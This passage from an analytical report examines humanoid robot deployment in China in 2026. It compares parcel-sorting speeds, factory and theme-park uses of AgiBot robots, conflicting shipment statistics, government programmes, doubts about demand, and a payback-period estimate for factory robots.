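Parcel sorting is the task where humanoids have come closest to human speed. In May 2026 the American company Figure streamed a ten-hour contest between its F.03 robot and an intern. Each had to find the barcode on a package and put the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. The intern sorted 12,924 packages, or one every 2.79 seconds, and the robot sorted 12,732, or one every 2.83 seconds, according to ProPakistani's *human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026). Figure chose the task, so the result shows what a robot can do at a task that suits it.

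Figure's robots could also sustain the work for days. During the same livestream, a group of them sorted 101,391 packages in 81 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to numbers collected in Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026).

Progress at a working logistics centre in Shenzhen was slower. CCTV's *闯关升级！迈入工作一线，人形机器人成“明星员工”* (2026) reported that three humanoids there began by sorting just over 100 parcels an hour. They made many errors, could not handle large parcels, and needed staff beside them. Six months later they were sorting 900 an hour, 85 percent of the human rate. The team had recorded many more examples of people grasping and turning parcels, and had rebuilt the sorting table with a slope so the robots had to turn and bend less.

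Percentages of human speed are hard to compare between sites. The Shenzhen figures imply that a person there sorts about 1,060 parcels an hour, while Figure's intern sorted almost 1,300. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) reported a rate of 800 an hour and a target of 1,600, which it called nearly as fast as people. It is unclear whether the 800 was for each of the eight robots or for all of them. If it was the total, each robot averaged only 100 an hour, about the same as the Shenzhen robots when they started.

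Small physical details can also hold up a job for weeks. CCTV reported that robots at a tablet factory in Nanchang, probably the one where AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots work, kept pressing the tablets' power buttons with their grippers, which made the inspection fail. An adjustable gripper that shifted the grip by a few millimetres solved the problem. Another robot jammed 31 times in one day.

For a parcel company, the number of such interruptions can matter more than speed. Łysoń wrote that Robotera claims an operational success rate above 90 percent for its postal robots but does not explain what the rate measures. Suppose it is the share of parcels that a robot handles correctly, and that a worker needs 30 seconds to fix each mistake. At 1,200 parcels an hour and a 10 percent failure rate, one robot's mistakes would keep a worker busy for the whole hour. At 1 percent, they would take six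 minutes to fix, so one worker could look after up to ten robots.

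## Where humanoid robots were being deployed in 2026

AgiBot said the 110 robots from Jinan would gradually go into tourism shows, public services, research and education, according to IT之家. The company did not mention factories, warehouses or parcel sorting in this plan, which covers only those robots.

Global Times wrote about large-scale deployment across the whole Chinese industry. Its examples were robots that sort parcels and pack phones, from two companies that took no part in the dance. 于 and colleagues described the stable operation of a hundred robots at one event as a key technical dividing line between laboratory samples and productive equipment. Later in its article, however, Global Times acknowledged that many applications were still pilots or in early commercial use.

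### Who has the 110 robots

Neither AgiBot nor the press named anyone who bought or rented the 110 robots, and no later report appears to have traced any of them to a workplace. Wang's remark that the demonstration site was the delivery site suggests that a customer was waiting, but he may only have meant that the robots were ready to ship. AgiBot could have sold them, leased them, lent them to universities or kept them for its own shows.

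于 and colleagues wrote that the robots were made by the Shandong embodied intelligence industry base ("embodied intelligence" is the usual Chinese term for AI that controls a physical machine). This is probably the Hengyuan Zhiqi base in Jinan's Tianqiao district. China Daily's *New embodied AI base drives Jinan's robotics ecosystem* (2026) reports that the base opened on 28 April 2026 with a total investment of 500 million yuan, about $73 million. The article does not mention AgiBot, so the link rests on the matching name. Shandong Television announced in September, in *恒元智启山东具身智能产业基地进入规模化量产*, that the base had started volume production. If it is the same base, the dancers were among its early products, and the record was good publicity for a new local factory.

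AgiBot has a similar arrangement in Chengdu, where it built a base with the Pidu district. The base gives the district a factory and helps AgiBot reach local customers. The partners signed the agreement in November 2025 and opened the base in May 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *智元联合创始人彭志辉：与成都共建的具身智能产业基地是“西南核心战略枢纽”*. In the same article, AgiBot co-founder Peng Zhihui said the company hoped to draw on the city's industry, its talent and its "open scenarios", meaning workplaces where it can try out robots.

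Jinan's government had similar reasons to welcome the dance. Shandong province has prioritised the city as one of four robot industry hubs, according to Haibao News' *Jinan's Humanoid Robot Industry Gains Momentum* (2026). But nobody has reported that the city or province paid for the event or ordered any of the robots.

### The metro pilots in Jinan

Public service was the one planned use that AgiBot was already trying out in Jinan. The company said it was piloting robots at several metro stations, including Olympic Sports Center and Zhuanshan West Road. IT之家 reported that the robots answered enquiries, gave directions, helped manage passenger flow and told visitors about the city's culture. AgiBot did not say how many robots were involved, whether any were A3s or how well they performed.

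A pilot on the Shenzhen metro is easier to judge because the operator published a result. A wheeled robot that guides visually impaired passengers helped 87 people at Huangmugang station over six months, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Metro to expand AI robotic guide dog service* (2026). That is only about one passenger every two days, but the operator found the robot useful enough to plan to expand the service to more stations. The most informative figures for Jinan would be the share of questions the robots answered correctly and the staff time they saved.

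### How many humanoid robots China makes

An official from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said on 19 October that China had made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to make more than 100,000 for the year. Market researchers counted far fewer. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collected three conflicting totals and concluded that the true number is unknown.

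| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Made in China | over 40,000 |
| Committee of 100, an industry body | Shipped by China | over 40,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Shipped by Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipped worldwide | over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped worldwide | about 19,100 |
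| IDC | Shipped, China's share | over 19,000 |

The Committee of 100's figure comes from *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). It matches the ministry's, but the committee wrote "shipped" and the ministry said "produced". Both could be true if makers shipped almost everything they built, but one of them may have used its term imprecisely.

Estimates of China's share of the world total also vary. Chinese makers shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A month later, the same site reported 77.9 percent in *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), this time citing the research firm IDC.

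The two percentages probably measure different things. IDC's figures imply a world total of about 24,400 robots, including about 5,400 outside China's share. If foreign companies had made all 5,400, they would have shipped almost ten times as many robots as the 97 percent share implies. More likely, IDC counted robots by where they were delivered, and most of the 5,400 were Chinese exports. This fits Smart Analytics Global's estimate, reported in China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026), that China accounted for more than 85 percent of demand.

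AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three quarters of the world total, ChinaTechNews reported. The two companies disagree about which is larger. Omdia ranked AgiBot first for 2025, with more than 5,100 robots, but Unitree publicly objected in January that it was the leader, according to 定焦One's *智元,想跟宇樹爭第一* (2026). China Money Network puts Unitree's 2025 shipments at 5,500, which would put it ahead. Smart Analytics Global ranked AgiBot first for the first half of 2026.

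### How wheels change the totals

The definition of a humanoid robot can change both the totals and the ranking. AgiBot's 15,000th robot, which left the production line on 28 June 2026, was a G2, a model with two arms that moves on wheels. *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势* (叶, 2026) called the 15,000 machines "embodied" robots, a term that can also cover four-legged ones, while *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) called them humanoid robots.

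AgiBot built six prototypes in 2023 and began volume production in August 2024. According to 叶, it passed 1,000 robots in January 2025, 5,000 at the end of that year and 10,000 in March 2026. It therefore made about 10,000 robots in the first half of 2026, more than half of Smart Analytics Global's world total. If a few thousand of these had wheels, counting only robots with legs would give a much smaller market than counting both.

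Counting only humanoid robots with legs would leave out most of those now working in factories. How a robot moves matters less to a buyer than whether it can do the job. But knowing which robots have legs is essential to judging whether skills from the Jinan dance are spreading into industry.

### Made, shipped, sold and in daily use

A robot counts as made when it leaves the production line, shipped when it leaves the manufacturer, and sold when a customer pays for it. It is in daily use when it does its job on ordinary days, which may happen months later or not at all.

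AgiBot's work with universities shows why shipments are not the same as sales. In October 2026, the company announced it would put more than 1,000 robots into more than 20 Chinese universities, including Peking University and Tsinghua University. 上观新闻's *投入2亿元、超千台机器人，智元牵手20余所高校布局具身智能人才培养* (2026) valued the robots and software memberships at 200 million yuan and described them as AgiBot's contribution. The article does not say whether the universities pay for any of the robots or memberships. If they don't, the robots could still be included in shipment totals.

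Robots may also need more work after they leave the factory. AgiBot's partner 元启创新 in Xiamen adapts the software and hardware of robots that customers have ordered and trains them for the job before sending them to the site, as 吴 (2026) reported in *厦门具身智能产业再添新引擎*. The partner delivered more than a thousand customised robots in its first year. AgiBot's shipment count would include these robots before they reached customers, and adding the partner's deliveries would count them twice.

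Robots also take time to set up for a job. AgiBot told the Shanghai Municipal Government's news site that its first factory workstation took about four months to go live and that later copies took one to two weeks. When shipments are growing fast, many of the robots shipped in a half-year will therefore not have started work by the end of it.

### A theme park with 350 robots

The closest match to AgiBot's plans for the Jinan robots is a large indoor theme park in Zhuhai, southern China, owned by the Chimelong group. More than 350 AgiBot robots work there, many of them A3s. They dance, do tai chi with human performers, guide visitors and play games with children. 任 (2026) described the project for the Economic Observer in *人形机器人的长隆首秀，它们被问倒，也学会了“放水”*.

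AgiBot had more than 300 robots ready when the park opened on 24 September, about a month after it signed the agreement with Chimelong in late August. Nine days before the opening, AgiBot's founder Deng Taihua decided there was too little to see and added 38 attractions, which needed almost 100 more robots. Chimelong bought the robots outright for an undisclosed price. The companies expected to have more than 1,000 in place by the end of the year.

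Some of the most popular attractions were technically trivial, such as rock-paper-scissors and board games. An obstacle race was harder on the robots. AgiBot planned to have one robot race visitors all day, but it couldn't keep up with the queue, so the company added two more to take turns.

A guide robot froze and needed an emergency repair, and a calligraphy robot sometimes stopped with its arm down until someone restarted its program. The calligraphy robot also needs a person to dip the brush in ink and put it in its hand. Outdoor conditions, especially rain, made the robots prone to faults, so they worked only in this park, although more than 40 performed an opening dance outside in the sun.

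More than 100 people, most of them AgiBot employees, looked after the 350 robots. At that ratio, the 110 robots from Jinan would need about 30. AgiBot planned to start with three robots per person and move to ten, then twenty. Until it reaches twenty, staff will remain the largest running cost, which AgiBot and Chimelong share.

The theme park is better evidence of large-scale deployment than the Jinan dance, because the robots have to work every day among visitors who behave unpredictably. Faults also do little damage there. For example, visitors laughed when a robot that explains porpoises couldn't say which were brothers and which were sisters.

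AgiBot is trying other kinds of reception work. More than 30 of its robots guided visitors and gave information at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, and the company listed projects with Guangzhou Railway and Sichuan Cultural Tourism. In September it released a video of the A3 Ultra greeting customers in a car showroom, making beds in a hotel and stocking shelves in a shop. 钛媒体's *全球首个规模化量产全尺寸人形机器人商用落地实景案例上线* (2026) called this a commercial deployment, but also described it as a way to test how several robots and people work together. The video shows what AgiBot wants to sell, and the report does not give the number of robots in use.

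### Factories and warehouses

The best-documented factory job for AgiBot's robots is at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang. Eight wheeled G2 robots put tablets into testing machines, take them out and return them to the line. During a live broadcast from 23 to 28 June 2026, they handled more than 17,500 tablets, according to 叶. AgiBot reported about 3,000 tablets per shift, more than 64 hours of operation in total and less than 4 percent of time lost to stoppages.

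These figures are consistent with one long shift a day, since 64 hours over six days is a little under 11 hours a day. In those 64 hours, the line handled 17,500 tablets, which is about 2,900 a day, or one about every 13 seconds of operation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's site said the trial ran 24 hours a day, but that would have taken 144 hours.

The reported success rates also differ. 叶 gave 99.99 percent, while Xinhua's *活力中国调研行｜浦江之畔，看机器人加速突围* (2026) reported a rate above 99 percent for the G2s at Longcheer. If the rate is the share of tablets handled correctly, 99.99 percent means about two mistakes in 17,500, and 99 percent means 175. The Shanghai site's separate figure of 100 percent is for telling good tablets from faulty ones. None of these sources reports how often a person had to step in, which would be a better measure of how independently the robots work.

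AgiBot said it connected the robots to the production line within 36 hours. But the G2 had been in the factory for testing since December 2025, and it was May before all eight robots were working on the line. The 36 hours therefore probably cover only the last part of the job.

Parcel sorting involves more robots at more sites. Robotera said in August 2026 that it had put more than 100 sorting robots into 15 warehouses, according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times. That averages about seven per warehouse. If the total includes the 45 robots at China Post's Hangzhou site, the other 14 warehouses average only about four each, which looks more like a series of pilots than routine use. Global Times gave no throughput, uptime or staffing figures for the 15 warehouses.

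Even less is known about the third case. The Chinese robot company DexForce said it had deployed robots to pack mobile devices on an assembly line at a factory of Lens Technology, a supplier to phone makers. Global Times did not report how many robots there were, how fast they worked or how much help they needed, so the case shows only that a large manufacturer was willing to try them.

AgiBot received orders worth several hundred million yuan for its G2 robot at launch, Xinhua reported, without naming the buyers. A smaller order is better documented. In August 2025 the car parts supplier Fulin bought nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled A2-W robots to move boxes at a plant in Mianyang, after a three-hour live broadcast of the robots at work. According to Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers*, the robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift and completed two full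 shifts during the broadcast. These "shifts" were therefore much shorter than a working day.

### What customers use the robots for

These announcements give a rough picture of demand, although they cover only projects that companies chose to publicise.

| Use | Project | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Chimelong theme park | over 350, with over 1,000 planned |
| Research and education | AgiBot's university programme | over 1,000 planned |
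| Reception | World Artificial Intelligence Conference | over 30, during the event |
| Factories | Fulin | nearly 100 ordered |
| Factories | Longcheer | 8 during the June trial |
| Logistics | Robotera's warehouses | over 100 |

The theme park alone has more robots than the three industrial projects combined. The university programme's total includes every type of robot AgiBot makes, even four-legged ones, so it overstates the number of humanoids. Still, entertainment and education account for most of the robots in these projects, and AgiBot named the same two areas for the robots from Jinan. The fast-growing rental market that Hu described for Yicai adds to the demand for shows. The G2 orders could make industry's share much larger, but Xinhua did not report how many robots they cover.

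AgiBot prefers to emphasise work other than stage performance. Ye listed seven jobs for which the company offers complete solutions: loading machines, moving industrial goods, sorting parcels, guiding visitors, retail service, security patrols and cleaning. The list omits performing, although AgiBot advertises the A3 as born for the stage. Companies may have a financial reason to stress industrial work, since investors probably expect factories to become a larger and steadier market than shows.

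### The government programme of June 2026

In June 2026 several Chinese ministries launched a programme to train humanoid robots in real workplaces. According to Global Times, it aims to develop more than 100 high-value uses and build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of robots by the end of the year. In October the industry ministry spoke of more than 300 priority uses for testing and deployment.

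The targets could be met without tens of thousands of robots at work by December, because a country can have the capacity to deploy robots without having customers for them. The number of uses is also a weak measure of success, because one robot on trial in a hotel and a thousand in warehouses could each count as one use. A better target would be the number of hours robots work without help.

A public testing centre in Fujian province collects data, works out each step of a job and looks for faults before a company offers a robot to customers. Its director, Yao Junfeng, told Wu that the centre takes a use "from 1 to 10" and leaves "from 10 to 10,000" to Yuanqi Chuangxin (元启创新). The centre covers six areas, including care for the elderly, stage performance and car assembly.

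Cities also fund robot projects. Xinhua reported that Shanghai provides up to 10 million yuan for projects that develop robots for particular uses, such as nursing, and has special funds to bring robots into real settings.

### Doubts about demand

With this much public support, some customers may be buying robots mainly because someone else is paying. Robot makers also provide support. AgiBot plans to spend more than 2 billion yuan over five years on research, education, partners and developers, an average of more than 400 million yuan a year. Its revenue in 2025 was 1.05 billion yuan, according to 王 and 张 (2026) in *活力中国调研行｜冲刺2万台，见证人形机器人“成气候”（上海科创“一公里”）*.

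The best evidence of demand is that some companies, including Chimelong and Fulin, have bought robots with their own money. 叶 also reported that AgiBot's manufacturing customers were moving from trial purchases to bulk orders. But AgiBot covers part of the running costs of Chimelong's robots. Repeat orders at full price, after the publicity has faded, would be stronger evidence.

China may also be building more factories than it needs. AgiBot claims it can produce more than 100,000 robots a year, about as many as the ministry expects from the whole country in 2026. The company expected to ship only 40,000 to 50,000, and to do that it would have to ship at least three times as many robots in the second half of the year as it made in the first. Its competitors are expanding too. EngineAI (2026) opened a plant in Shenzhen in May and said it was ready for deliveries on the scale of 10,000 robots.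 Unitree expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan from its stock market listing.

AgiBot describes its production as flexible and driven by orders, so it may not have to pay for the full 100,000 while demand is lower. Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, said the main obstacle to large-scale adoption was finding enough uses that make commercial sense, rather than manufacturing. An investor told 定焦One that the industry's prospects would be worth nothing if it did not find real demand in 2026.

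Yao Maoqing, the AgiBot executive in charge of its factory robots, argues that the robots fill jobs people no longer want. Tablet inspection is repetitive, and workers can't bring their phones, which puts off younger people. If a factory cannot fill a job, it should compare the robot's cost with the value of lost production, which can be much higher than a wage. Where workers are available, the robot's cost has to be competitive with their pay.

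### When a robot pays for itself

A simple estimate shows when a factory robot can compete. The time until it has paid for itself is

T = C / [s · (v · w − k / n) − m]

where C is the price of the robot, s is the number of shifts it works per day, v is its speed compared with a person's, w is the yearly cost of one worker, k is the yearly cost of one technician, n is the number of robots that each technician looks after, and m is the yearly cost of repairs and power.

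Fulin paid tens of millions of yuan for nearly 100 robots, so a price of 300,000 yuan each is plausible. Suppose that a worker costs 90,000 yuan a year, a technician 150,000, and repairs and power 30,000 per robot. The robot works at 85 percent of human speed, the rate reached by the parcel sorters in Shenzhen. If it works one shift a day and each technician looks after ten robots, the result is

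T = 300,000 / (0.85 × 90,000 − 150,000 / 10 − 30,000) = 300,000 / 31,500 ≈ 9.5 years

The next table uses the three staffing levels that AgiBot has planned for the theme park.

| Robots per technician | One shift a day | Two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | 13 years |
| 10 | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 7.7 years | 2.8 years |

AgiBot gives the A3 a design life of up to three years. A factory robot that lasted that long would pay for itself only in the best of these six cases. Lowering the price would help less than using fewer technicians. Even at 200,000 yuan, a robot that works two shifts and shares a technician with two others would take almost nine years to pay for itself.

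The calculation is very different for a theme park. AgiBot's 2025 revenue was roughly 200,000 yuan for each humanoid it shipped. At that price, 350 robots would cost 70 million yuan, or about 23 million a year if they last three years. A hundred support staff would add 15 million a year. With 10,000 visitors a day, as in the first weeks at Zhuhai, the total is about 10 yuan per visitor, excluding repairs, computing and network costs.

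That is a small part of the price of a day out, and Chimelong can recover it without replacing any workers if the robots attract enough extra visitors or lead people to spend a little more. Chimelong has no plans to raise its ticket prices in the short term, so recovering the cost depends largely on whether families still want to play rock-paper-scissors with a robot on their second visit.
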